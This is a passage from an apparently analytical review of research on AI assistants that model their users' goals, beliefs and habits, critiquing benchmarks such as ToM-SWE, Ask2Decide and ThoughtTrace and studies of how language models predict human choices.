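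The gain probably comes from the profile helping the agent get information out of the user, since a developer's taste in branch names cannot affect whether a program passes its tests. The simulated user has the complete problem description and some hints about the solution. In one published profile, the user ignores any question that comes after work has begun, replies in fewer than 15 words and, when asked several things at once, usually answers only the first. An agent that knows this will ask its most important question at the start instead of waiting until the user will no longer answer.

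Much of this advantage comes from the benchmark's design. Its designers defined each simulated user's style by three settings: brief or detailed messages, questions at the start or throughout, and short or long answers. The partner agent's instructions for writing a profile list the same three settings as things to look for. GPT-5 also rewrote the past sessions to make the messages fit the profile. The partner was therefore looking for a pattern the designers had put there, and this pattern determined whether the simulated user would answer. Real developers have habits too, but few would refuse to answer a useful question because it came late.

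Without a partner, the coding agent's score depended heavily on the simulated user. It solved 51.9 per cent of the ambiguous tasks but at most 18.1 per cent of those with histories, although both sets come from the same collection of problems. With the partner, its score fell only from 63.4 per cent to just under 60, so the user model made up for most of the loss caused by the more difficult users.

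The gain of 11.5 points on the ambiguous tasks is a better guide to the method's value, because those simulated users had no profile to discover. But on these tasks too, the partner gave the coding agent a second opinion on the problem, and Zhou and colleagues did not test a partner that offered general advice without modelling the user.

A retrieval-only version, in which the coding agent searched the old transcripts itself, solved fewer tasks than the version with the partner for all three coding models tested. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 14.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 18.7 per cent for the agent with no history. In a preliminary run on about 100 tasks, a single agent that handled both the code and the user model solved 27 per cent. The gain therefore seems to depend on both the summarised profile and the separate agent, not just on access to the history. The partner can be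 a weak model, however. With the small GPT-5 nano as the partner, the pair solved 38 per cent of 100 sampled tasks. This added 2 cents a session to the coding agent's cost of about $1.08.

According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the underlying collection of 500 problems was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

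These faults affect both agents in a comparison, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the differences. They could still inflate the benefit of asking. If a test rejects a correct program for lacking a detail that the description never mentions, an agent that asks may pass because the simulated user's hints happen to contain that detail.

The simulated users also rated each session from 1 to 5. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the average rating was 2.57 for the agent alone, 3.09 with retrieval and 3.62 with the partner. Zhou and colleagues checked 30 ratings by hand, and their own judgements correlated with the simulated users' ratings at 0.86.

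Successful sessions usually got higher ratings, but failed ones got high ratings more often with the partner than without it (21.5 per cent against 8.8). Zhou and colleagues count this as a strength. They read 44 such cases and concluded that the agent had earned the ratings by investigating carefully and communicating clearly, and had not misled the user about the outcome. But the developer would still have a program that does not work, and in Planorama, how much people liked a plan was a poor guide to whether it helped them.

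### Naming the goals a user left out

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can find missing goals, whereas the agent in ToM-SWE mostly had to find missing details of a repair. They generated 500 standard planning problems, 100 in each of five domains, including Blocksworld (a robot stacks blocks) and Rovers (planetary exploration). They removed one to five goals from each request and added two to four false facts to the user's picture of the world. The language model received the true situation, the user's picture of it, the stated goals and the plan that the user expected the robot to follow, and had to list all of the user's goals.

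In one example, the user wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's hand, but states only the first. An answer counts as fully correct if it includes all three goals and nothing else.

The test thus gives the language model a complete and accurate record of the user's beliefs, which no real assistant has. It measures only how well the model infers the goals from those beliefs and the expected plan.

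None of the models asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence that they would not ask in practice, because they had been told to say what the goals could be and to give the final answer in a specified format. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told three of the models to write questions. Another language model, given the true goals, played the user and answered the questions. The three models then used the answers to list the goals again.

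The table shows the share of fully correct answers for two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B. Each cell has two figures, one for each wording of the prompt. The averages give each domain equal weight.

| Model and domain | Without questions | With questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Blocksworld | 13%, 11% | 42%, 47% |
| Gemma, average of five domains | 18%, 12% | 24%, 27% |
| Qwen, Rovers | 52%, 43% | 37%, 32% |
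| Qwen, average of five domains | 29%, 23% | 24%, 24% |

Gemma's improvement in Blocksworld is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated user often listed every goal outright and the model then only had to copy the list. More surprisingly, the share of fully correct answers stayed below half. Chen and colleagues found a similar difficulty with clarified requirements in *Trip+*.

As Qwen's performance in Rovers declined, the share of its answers that included goals the user did not have rose from 5 or 6 per cent before the exchange to 34 or 40 per cent after it. The simulated user's replies contained much besides goals, such as explanations of why the plan included a certain step, and some of their claims were false. Qwen may have treated such remarks as goals. An assistant that did this with the Lisbon organiser might hear that the old trams are always full and plan a trip without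 them, even though the organiser would be happy to ride a crowded one.

Some of the questions were good. In Rovers, the expected plan included calibrating a camera for a certain target, so a model asked whether the user wanted a picture of that target. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method extracts this kind of evidence from a mistaken plan.

The experiment used fairly small models, and many runs hit the 20-minute limit or exceeded the amount of text a model could take in. Gemma completed only about 60 of the 100 Rovers problems. The false beliefs were also added at random, whereas real users tend to be wrong in predictable ways, for example by assuming that an assistant checks live prices.

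### Which missing facts are worth a question

Every question takes some of the user's time, so an assistant should ask about the facts that would change its plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that measures whether language models do this. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows facts that are missing from the request and the records. In one task, the records allow vehicle 1 to return at 11:40, but the operator knows that it must be back by 10:00 today.

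A conventional optimisation program that has all the facts scores each plan. An unworkable plan has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. Tang and colleagues use this loss to define the value of a missing fact, which they call its regret:

regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

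The regret is the worst-case loss of the safest plan available when the planner does not know the fact. In an invented Lisbon example, the cheapest house costs €1,000 and has steep stairs, and a ground-floor house costs €1,200. The assistant does not know whether anyone in the group has trouble with stairs. The cheapest house has a loss of 0 if nobody does and 1 if somebody does. The ground-floor house has a loss of 0.2 if nobody does and 0 if somebody does. The ground-floor house is safer because its worst-case loss is only 0.2, so the regret is 0.2. If both houses cost €1,000, the assistant could book the ground-floor one without asking, and the regret would be 0.

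Every task also contains decoys, which Tang and colleagues call twins. A twin resembles a fact that matters but has a regret of 0. For example, Vehicle 2 also has to be back early, but the best plan is the same with or without that requirement.

A fact may not be worth asking about even if it lowers the best possible result. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but does not change the best recipe, so the regret is 0. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe, and the regret is 0.093.

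The value of a question also depends on what the assistant already knows. The deadline for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 if the assistant knows only the records, but 0.007 once it knows all the other facts. A limit of 25 minutes per ride has a regret of 0 with only the records and 0.141 with all the other facts. Regret measures how much an answer would change the plan, which CogInstrument's rule for choosing questions does not estimate. But calculating regret requires a complete mathematical model of the problem, which is feasible for a fleet of vehicles and much harder for a holiday among friends.

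Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator. Each model could question the operator before submitting a plan, then revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejected it.

| Model | Unworkable first plans | Unworkable final plans | Relevant facts learned before the first plan | Twins learned before the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
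| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5 to 28 per cent of their first plans were unworkable. They could solve most of the problems but did not find out what the problems were. Asking more questions did not help much. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37 per cent of the relevant facts and 39 per cent of their twins.

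The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" yields nothing. Tang and colleagues introduced this rule because the agent could otherwise obtain every fact at once. A real dispatcher would probably answer the general question by mentioning at least the day's most obvious problem, so these results may be worse than they would be with a cooperative colleague.

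### How people answer

Tang and colleagues also asked 19 people to play the operator. They completed 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, all with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. Their replies averaged 24 characters, against 35 for the uncalibrated simulated user, a language model with a simple prompt. The largest difference was in replies to wrong plans. In 43 per cent of these, people rejected the plan or gave a hint but left out the fact that would have corrected it. The uncalibrated simulated user left it out in 7 per cent.

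The participants had the facts in front of them, and the screen could show whether each plan would work. An organiser with six friends and a full inbox has neither aid, so simulated users may differ even more from ordinary users. Tang and colleagues cite several earlier comparisons with similar findings, in which simulated users were wordier and more polite than real people and disclosed information earlier and more completely.

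To narrow the gap, Tang and colleagues built a simulated operator that samples its behaviours at the rates they observed in people. It left out the correcting fact in 48 per cent of replies. Averaged across 11 measures of how operators reply, it differed from people about half as much as the uncalibrated version did. The four models in the table talked to this calibrated operator. The researchers chose it from several versions by comparing them with the same pool of human replies, so it may match new people less well.

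The choice of operator affected the plans less than it affected the replies. DeepSeek's first plans were unworkable in 33 per cent of sessions with people and 48 per cent of those with the uncalibrated simulated user. People disclosed slightly more facts per reply, which may explain the difference. After revisions, the figures were 7.6 and 6.1 per cent, a difference too small to interpret with 22 tasks.

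For the other tests in this area, the likely error depends on how the simulated user behaves. If the simulated user gives complete answers, the test exaggerates the benefit of asking questions. Sikes and Sreedharan's simulated user did this whenever it listed all the goals. The simulated user in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) answers a question with the exact text that the experimenters removed from the task, so a vague question works as well as a precise one and the model never has to interpret a partial answer.

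The bias may cause ToM-SWE's ambiguous tasks to understate the value of user models. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users tend to know too much and comply too readily. If an agent can get any fact by asking, it gains little from inferring or remembering one. A developer who has noticed a fault but not diagnosed it could not give the same hints, so a user model might help more in that case than the 11.5 points indicate. In the tasks with histories, some simulated users are unrealistic in the opposite way, because they withhold answers to fit their profile.

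### A causal graph that overrules the language model

An experimenter can also simulate the task without simulating a user. Basu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Augmenting large language models with psychologically grounded models of causal reasoning*, using seven household objects, including a wall lamp, a bicycle and a toilet. In the assembly tasks, a language model had to work out which parts fit together. In the troubleshooting tasks, it had to find the part or connection that caused a fault. The model proposed one action at a time and scored higher the more steps it saved.

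The researchers combined the language model with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show which parts affect which others. Their program gives each connection in the graph a probability of 0.9 of being relevant and every other connection 0.1. It then handles each proposal as follows:

1. If the language model repeats an earlier action or names a part that does not exist, the program discards the proposal and takes the most probable untried action.
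2. If the proposed action matches the graph, the program carries it out.
3. If the action is possible but not in the graph, the program replaces its probability of 0.1 with the average of 0.1 and its confidence in the language model. It then takes the most probable action overall.

The researchers set this confidence at 0.7 for two of the three language models, o3-mini and o4-mini. The average is then 0.4, which is lower than the 0.9 of any untried action in the graph. Basu and colleagues write that a language model can prevail by repeating its suggestion often enough, but that seems impossible with these settings, since repeated averaging with 0.7 can never raise the value above 0.7. The language model's suggestions of such actions therefore prevail only when it has run out of actions that the graph supports.

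| Increase in average score from adding the graph | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 305% | 8.2% | 32% |
| Troubleshooting | 57% | 9.6% | 12% |

The 305 per cent increase is from a low baseline. GPT-4o often repeated actions that had already failed, even though every prompt listed its past actions and included an instruction not to repeat them. The first rule prevents this, but so would a program that only blocked repeats and used no human knowledge. Basu and colleagues did not test such a program. The gains for the two stronger models were much smaller, and all three models are now old.

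The wall lamp task is better evidence that the graph itself helps. When the lamp gave no light, o3-mini without the graph tried to check a socket that this simplified lamp did not have. Its score rose from 57 to 90 per cent of the maximum when it was given the graph. The language models also contributed something beyond the graph, since on average they were better at troubleshooting with it than a conventional planner was.

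Basu and colleagues drew the graphs themselves, using expert knowledge from the internet, so the graphs describe how the objects work, which may differ from what a particular user believes. The group's earlier work found that imperfect graphs from lay people also helped a conventional planner, but deferring to a user's beliefs is risky when those beliefs are wrong. If a user is convinced that a dead lamp needs a new bulb, their graph would omit the cord, and the program would try everything in the graph before it checked the cord. A travel assistant built this way would accept a client's belief that four days are enough for the Maldives.

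### Training on whole conversations

ToM-SWE writes down what it learns about a user, but developers can also train a language model to handle conversations well without an explicit user model. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, and *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains agents with simulated users.

A simulated user can continue the conversation after a candidate reply, and training can then reward the reply based on how the whole conversation turns out. Ordinary preference training scores one reply at a time, so a clarifying question can lose to a finished itinerary. When the score covers the whole conversation, the question gets credit for the better plan it leads to. Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation is similar, but it simulates what happens after the conversation has ended.

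The behaviour such training produces depends on how the simulated user responds to mistakes. In an invented example, two of the six Lisbon friends have dropped out. Half of the simulated organisers chose the house for its space and would now prefer two double rooms, while the other half want to keep it for its kitchen. A correct final plan scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each extra exchange lowers the score by 0.1. An assistant that asks about the house first always gets the plan right and scores 0.9.

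An assistant that immediately books the two double rooms is right half the time. Otherwise, the organiser rejects the plan, and the assistant can correct it only if the organiser gives the reason. If organisers do so in 93 per cent of cases, as often as the uncalibrated simulated user in Ask2Decide gave the correcting fact, the average score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.93 − 0.1) = 0.915, and training would favour guessing. If they do so in 57 per cent of cases, as people did, the average falls to 0.735, and training would favour asking. Training with an overly helpful simulated user can therefore give an assistant a habit that works badly with people.

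An advantage of this kind of training is that nobody has to decide in advance what a profile should record. In ToM-SWE, the designers chose what to look for, and their list matched how they had built the simulated users. But a user cannot read or correct what a trained model has learned, and training on many simulated people teaches the model what works for most of them. The model would still need a particular developer's history to know that they never answer late questions.

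A system could use both methods, with a trained model to ask the questions and a profile to store the answers. Zhou and colleagues mention *CollabLLM*, but their baselines do not include a model trained this way, so their results don't show whether a separate profile helps more than teaching the coding agent to ask its most important question first.

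## Comparisons of model predictions with records of human thought and choice

Real users, unlike simulated ones, have no written profile that researchers can check an assistant's guesses against. If a language model could work out from an ordinary conversation what its user wants and why, a planning system might not need a separate user model. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this by comparing the models' predictions with what people did and, more recently, with what people reported thinking.

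Early tests compared models' predictions with people's actions. *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions* (2024) gave language models a player's earlier routes through a game with targets of different values and asked them to predict the player's next route. It compared their answers with the predictions of a cognitive model based on instance-based learning, a theory in which people choose by recalling similar past situations. The task has several steps, but the routes record only what the player did, not the reasoning behind it.

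### Collecting thoughts during a conversation

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to write down thoughts they left out of their conversations with a chatbot. They recruited 1,058 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each participant chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes for each with the chatbot, without knowing which of 20 language models it ran on. Participants could annotate each of their messages with their reasons for sending it, and each reply with their reaction to it. The chatbot never received these notes.

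The study produced 2,155 conversations with 17,058 messages and 10,174 thoughts. Common topics included travel, food and daily life. One person asked for help preparing for a trip, and their notes showed they were anxious and had little experience of travelling abroad. They found the chatbot's checklist generic and thought it overlooked the conference they were going to. Their next message just asked for a structured breakdown, without any complaint.

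GPT-5.4 classified 36.9 per cent of the reasons as describing the motive or goal behind the task, and 13.1 per cent as describing circumstances or constraints. These two kinds of reason are the most important to include in a user model for planning. Plain approval made up 72.2 per cent of the reactions, and most of the others were complaints about the content, the presentation, or the length and breadth of a reply.

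Users mostly kept building on the task regardless of what they thought of the last reply, so a system cannot treat a follow-up request as a sign of satisfaction. Jin and colleagues searched the same conversations for dissatisfied users and found 1,000 usable cases in the private reactions and 450 in the messages.

### How well language models guessed the thoughts

Jin and colleagues then gave three language models the conversation up to a message and asked why the user had sent it. They also asked how the user had felt about a reply, and for this question the models could usually also read the user's next message. A language model from another company compared each guess with the user's note. It scored the guess 1 for no meaningful overlap, 2 for minimal overlap, 3 for capturing part of the thought but not its core, and 5 for the same meaning.

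| Average score out of 5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a message | 2.83 | 3.02 | 2.94 | 2.93 |
| Reactions to a reply | 2.36 | 2.87 | 2.40 | 2.54 |

On a slightly different scale, the users' own messages scored 3.22 for how much of the reason they conveyed. A model that repeated the message might have done about as well as one that tried to infer the reason for it.

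Some of the errors show that reactions were harder to infer because a user's next message could fit either satisfaction or dissatisfaction. One user, who needed a quick meal before the gym, received a suggestion that involved a microwave and replied that they did not have one. GPT-5.4 inferred that they were partly dissatisfied, but their note praised the detail of the answer. Another user asked for a three-day exercise plan, received one with pages of extra advice on nutrition, and then asked for a diet plan. Gemini inferred that they were satisfied, but their note said that they wanted only the exercises.

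Jin and colleagues did not ask people to make the same guesses, so the scores do not show how far the models fall short of a perceptive human. Some notes, such as "trying to conclude", were also too vague for anyone to match.

### What the reported thoughts added to prediction

A second experiment tested whether the notes help a language model predict the user's next message. A judge scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for similarity in meaning to the real message. The three models averaged 21.6 with the conversation alone and 30.6 with the user's notes added.

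The 41.7 per cent gain that Jin and colleagues report amounts to nine points. The judge's instructions define 25 as minimal overlap and 50 as a partial match, so even with the notes, the typical prediction had little in common with what the user typed. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 14.2 points, about twice as much as either of the other models.

In a conversation about Paris, the chatbot produced a long five-day itinerary. The user noted that this was too much information and that the chatbot should narrow it down. When the three models didn't see this note, two predicted that the user would supply details such as dates and interests, and the third predicted that the user would ask when to go. When they saw it, all three predicted that the user would ask for a shorter list. The user then asked for the top three things to do.

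Notes could also make predictions worse. One user who was learning the piano complained about bullet points in a private note but did not mention them in the next message, and all three models predicted that message less well with the note than without it. People do not say everything they think, so a system also has to estimate which thoughts they will act on.

The experiment probably overstates what notes would add in ordinary use. It included only cases where a language model had rated the notes at least 4 out of 5 for revealing something the conversation did not. Participants could also write notes at any time, even after their ten minutes were up, and a reaction written after the next message may partly describe that message.

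All of the gain came from thoughts that users reported. A thought that a system infers from the conversation may organise the text usefully, but it gives the predictor no new evidence about the user. With average scores between 2.5 and 3, many inferred thoughts would also be wrong. Jin and colleagues did not test whether inferred thoughts improve predictions, so the nine-point gain is evidence for asking users or letting them correct a user model, not for silent inference.

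### Training on reported dissatisfaction

Jin and colleagues also used the notes to create training data. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each reply that had dissatisfied a user to address the complaint in the user's note. They then used direct preference optimisation to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, to prefer the rewrites to the originals. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on rewrites based on users' follow-up messages, from their own conversations and from WildChat, an older collection of chats.

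They tested the model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were better than a reference model's. The win rates below are adjusted for style.

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Training pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22.5% |
| Rewrites based on WildChat messages | 1,000 | 41.5% |
| Rewrites based on *ThoughtTrace* messages | 450 | 43.6% |
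| Rewrites based on *ThoughtTrace* notes | 1,000 | 48.1% |

The reported gain of 25.6 per cent is the difference in percentage points between the first and last rows. Rewrites based on ordinary messages account for 21.1 of those points. The notes added the other 4.5, but the model that used them also had more than twice as many training pairs. Jin and colleagues fairly count the additional pairs as an advantage of collecting thoughts, but they leave it unclear whether each note improved the model more than a message would have.

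They also did not test rewrites made without feedback. Some of the improvement may have come from imitating GPT-5.4, which is a much stronger model than Qwen3.5-4B.

The result concerns general requests from people outside the study. It suggests that preference training works better when the comparisons reflect what dissatisfied people privately thought. But the trained model has no record of any particular user, and the answer people prefer may not be the one that helps them, as with the plans in Planorama.

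### How reporting may change thinking

People may think differently when they know they will have to explain themselves. Jin and colleagues suggest that participants may have adopted clearer or more extreme preferences because these are easier to put into words. They therefore treat the notes as reports of thoughts, which may differ from the thoughts participants had. The tutorial may have strengthened this effect by telling participants that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their thoughts. People also cannot report judgements they make automatically.

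Asking people for their reasons while they plan may change their plans as well as distort the measurements, because someone who invents a reason when asked may then plan around it. An experiment could estimate the size of this effect by having a random half of the participants write their notes only after the conversation, and comparing what the two halves type during it.

### People choose less rationally than language models expect

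A system that infers goals from choices also needs a model of how people choose, which the rationality parameter β provides in inverse planning. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models' assumptions about how people choose. It used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, which is $5 for both gambles in this example. A strictly rational gambler picks the gamble with the higher expected value.

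The researchers asked each model to predict a participant's choice, either by answering immediately or by reasoning step by step first. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, which predicted the choices best.

| Correlation of GPT-4 Turbo's predictions with | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble with the higher expected value | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| People's actual choices | 0.60 | 0.64 |

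People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. Reasoning therefore led the model to predict that people nearly always calculate expected value, but hardly improved its predictions of their actual choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to the human participants' choices.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured it. After reasoning, the models gave one fixed answer to each problem, whereas the human data show the share of people who picked each gamble. But the models still leaned towards expected value when the researchers asked them to estimate these shares, though the correlations were slightly lower.

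This assumption could mislead a travel assistant. Suppose a non-refundable flight to Lisbon costs €200, a refundable one costs €260, and the organiser thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of cancelling. The refundable ticket costs €208 on average (0.8 × €260), €8 more than the non-refundable one. The organiser buys it anyway, because losing €200 would be annoying. An assistant that assumed the organiser was minimising the average cost would infer that they put the chance of cancelling above 23 per cent. It might then delay booking the house for a trip that the organiser expects to take.

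In another experiment, the models had to infer people's preferences from their choices. They ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets, or between sets of electric shocks, by how strongly each suggested that the person preferred a certain item. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking correlated with that of human observers at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks.

Earlier psychological studies found that observers assume others choose almost perfectly rationally. So the language model interprets choices much as people do, and both can be wrong about the person choosing. Agreement with observers' judgments, which Ying and colleagues used to evaluate NIPE, therefore does not show that a system has understood the person it observes.

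### Base models predict people better than assistants do

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and nobody seems to have directly repeated their experiment on 2026 models. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They compiled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. It includes many choices between gambles, the two-step task that psychologists use to study planning and habit, and the NIPE experiment.

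The study compares base models, trained only to predict the next word in a large body of text, with versions trained further to act as assistants, reason or process images. Each model processes a participant's session and assigns a probability to every response the participant made. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over responses, so lower is better. A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.22, and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.21 for a typical response.

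Base models scored better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These figures are effect sizes (the difference between two scores divided by how much scores vary), and researchers usually call an effect size of around 0.2 small.

The gap has widened over time. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving. One possible reason is that instruction-following models give more uniform answers than people, which would lower the probability they assign to less common responses. But these models were also less accurate at naming the most likely response, so uniformity cannot fully explain the gap.

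The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports average gaps by subject from 0.06 for economic games to 0.18 for language experiments, so the gap for gambles must lie between them. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding but does not replicate it, because the score measures how badly a model predicts people, not whether it errs by expecting them to calculate more than they do.

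Binz and colleagues also tested whether a profile improves predictions. They put a participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available, before the transcript. The effect was practically zero (between −0.02 and 0.02). However, the transcript already contained the person's earlier responses, which may have made the background facts redundant. A user model for planning would also hold different facts. For example, a note about cooking together would explain much more about why a group wants a house than knowing that the organiser is 35.

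### What this implies for preference training

Post-training combines several steps, such as imitating good answers, learning from comparisons and practising problems with known solutions. Binz and colleagues compared models before and after the whole process, so their results do not show that preference training causes the gap. They suggest that training on human feedback moves models away from predicting human language, and that training on reasoning replaces human biases with correct answers. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require comparing the same model after each step. The Olmo models would suit such a test because they are fully open and reproducible.

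Further training can also improve predictions of people, so its effect depends on what it rewards. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model that researchers had trained on an earlier part of the collection. On new tasks, it predicted people better than it had before that training, with an effect size of 0.28.

Predicting a mistake is different from helping someone avoid it, so the results don't show that base models would make better planning assistants. A base model might correctly predict that the organiser will overlook the taxi fare, but an assistant should point it out. The results do weaken the case for using the same model to predict users and advise them. A system could use one model to advise the user and another, trained on human behaviour, to predict them, much as ToM-SWE gives its coding agent a separate partner. The study included only open-weight models, so the gap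 could differ in the leading commercial assistants.

### Tracking what others know

Language models do better on other tests of what they understand about people. In the classic false-belief test, a character leaves a room, someone moves an object, and a child has to say where the character will look for it. Leading language models pass such tests, but they may have learned the answers from the many published examples. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) note in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* that doubts persist about what the test measures in language models.

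Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether language models can act on what others know. In his text-based game, players watch objects go into containers and sometimes leave the room while others move the objects. At the end, one player must name what a certain container holds, and a right answer earns a point. Before that, the model may tell or ask a player something, which deducts half a point, or pass with no deduction. It should inform a teammate who has missed a change, but pass if the teammate already knows the answer.

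Of the 28 models that Ackerman tested, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to act without reasoning first. The most recent ones matched people at judging what others knew. However, without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognising that it might have missed something and should ask. With reasoning, the best models were almost perfect at everything tested.

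Ackerman recruited the ten people in the human baseline through online groups on AI alignment. He uses the baseline only to show that people can do the tasks, so the claim that models "matched people" is rough.

In a further check directly relevant to user models, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and left the rest of the game unchanged. The table shows averages for models that had done at least partly well and had to act without reasoning. Always choosing the same action would score 50 per cent.

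| What the model had to judge | With the story | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model itself knows the answer | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Whether the teammate knows the answer | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Whether the teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% |

In another check, Ackerman asked models directly what a teammate falsely believed, and they answered correctly 99.7 per cent of the time. A model can therefore state what someone believes without using that belief to decide what to do, and a written list of beliefs can help it use them. The list in this test was always correct, but a system's record of a real user's beliefs would not always be.

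The models' weakness in judging their own knowledge could matter in planning. The Lisbon organiser believes the assistant has checked tonight's prices. To correct that belief, the assistant has to recognise that the prices may have changed since it last saw them. Letting the model reason first would probably help, as it did in the game.

### Adding mental variables to predictions

Fei and Zhao's Mental World Modeling also relies on writing mental states down. According to *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026), the method represents a scene's physical and mental state together, works out what the scene looks like to one person, and simulates how both would change after each possible action. Moving a cup across a table, for example, could be an act of care, an apology or a trick, depending on what the people involved believe.

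Assodigitale's *Un nuovo modello per agenti AI integra credenze e intenzioni umane* (2026) reports results for eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The test had 448 scenes told in text, pictures or video, each with six possible responses. Scores are out of 100 and combine how many of a model's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found.

| Method | Average score |
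|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Most common of several answers | 77.9 |
| Mental World Modeling | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

Comparing the method with direct answers exaggerates its benefit, since taking the most common of several answers already scores 14.6 points higher than answering directly. Removing the mental variables is a better test, and it lowers the average score by 12.1 points, to about 75.8, slightly below the score from taking the most common answer. The method's advantage therefore seems to come from the mental variables and not just from the extra steps. The improvement was larger in scenes about relations between people (26.4 points) than in those about objects (14 points).

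The reference answers came from people who judged the scenes, so the test measures agreement with observers. As with the sweets and shocks, observers can agree with one another and still be wrong about the person they are judging.

Each scene also requires only one decision, whereas a user model has to remain accurate throughout a conversation. *Human-Oriented World Model* describes a way to do this that resembles inverse planning. The system predicts how the person's state will change, compares the prediction with new observations, and starts the next prediction from the corrected estimate.

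### Why the results differ

Ackerman tested models from the same GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6 series that Jin and colleagues used, so newer models doing better cannot alone explain the contrast between these results and *ThoughtTrace*. These models can track what a teammate knows and still fail to work out why someone sent a message.

The tasks differ in how far the available information determines the answer. In Ackerman's game, what a player knows depends on who was in the room, and the story includes that information. The Mental World Modeling scenes offer six responses, and people scored 98.5, so the right one is usually clear. A planning conversation may never include the deciding fact. If the organiser types only that the group wants a house, the reason could be space, a kitchen or a garden. If all three are equally likely, even the most capable language model will guess correctly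 only a third of the time without further evidence.

The answer format also affects scores. A model can pick the right answer from a list by ruling out the others, but it has many more ways to miss the user's point when it must describe a thought in its own words. Researchers could test how much the format matters by asking models and people to choose among several possible reasons for each *ThoughtTrace* message, including the user's own. If the models did well, the open format would explain much of their low scores. If both models and people did badly, the conversations probably don't contain enough information to identify the user's reason.

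A planning system can already use the easier task. It could have the language model suggest space, a kitchen and a garden as possible reasons for choosing the house, then ask the organiser which of them applies.

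## Observation of people using such systems in daily work

The Lisbon organiser would probably answer a question about the house if a researcher were watching, but might ignore it or switch the assistant off on an ordinary working day. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried their partner agent with developers doing their own work. The agent keeps a profile of each developer and advises a coding agent.

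### Three weeks with 17 developers

The 17 professional developers already used OpenHands, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal. They installed a version with the partner agent and used it on their everyday tasks for three weeks. Over 209 sessions, the partner made 174 suggestions, some at the coding agent's request and some at the developer's. The developer could accept, modify or reject each suggestion.

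Developers accepted 74.1 per cent of the suggestions unchanged and 12.1 per cent with modifications, 86.2 per cent in all, and rejected the remaining 24 suggestions. The acceptance rate was 92 per cent for questions about understanding code, 82.5 per cent for troubleshooting and 79.4 per cent for miscellaneous requests. The paper presents 79.4 per cent as the low end of the range but gives 75.2 per cent for development work, a figure that may count only suggestions accepted unchanged.

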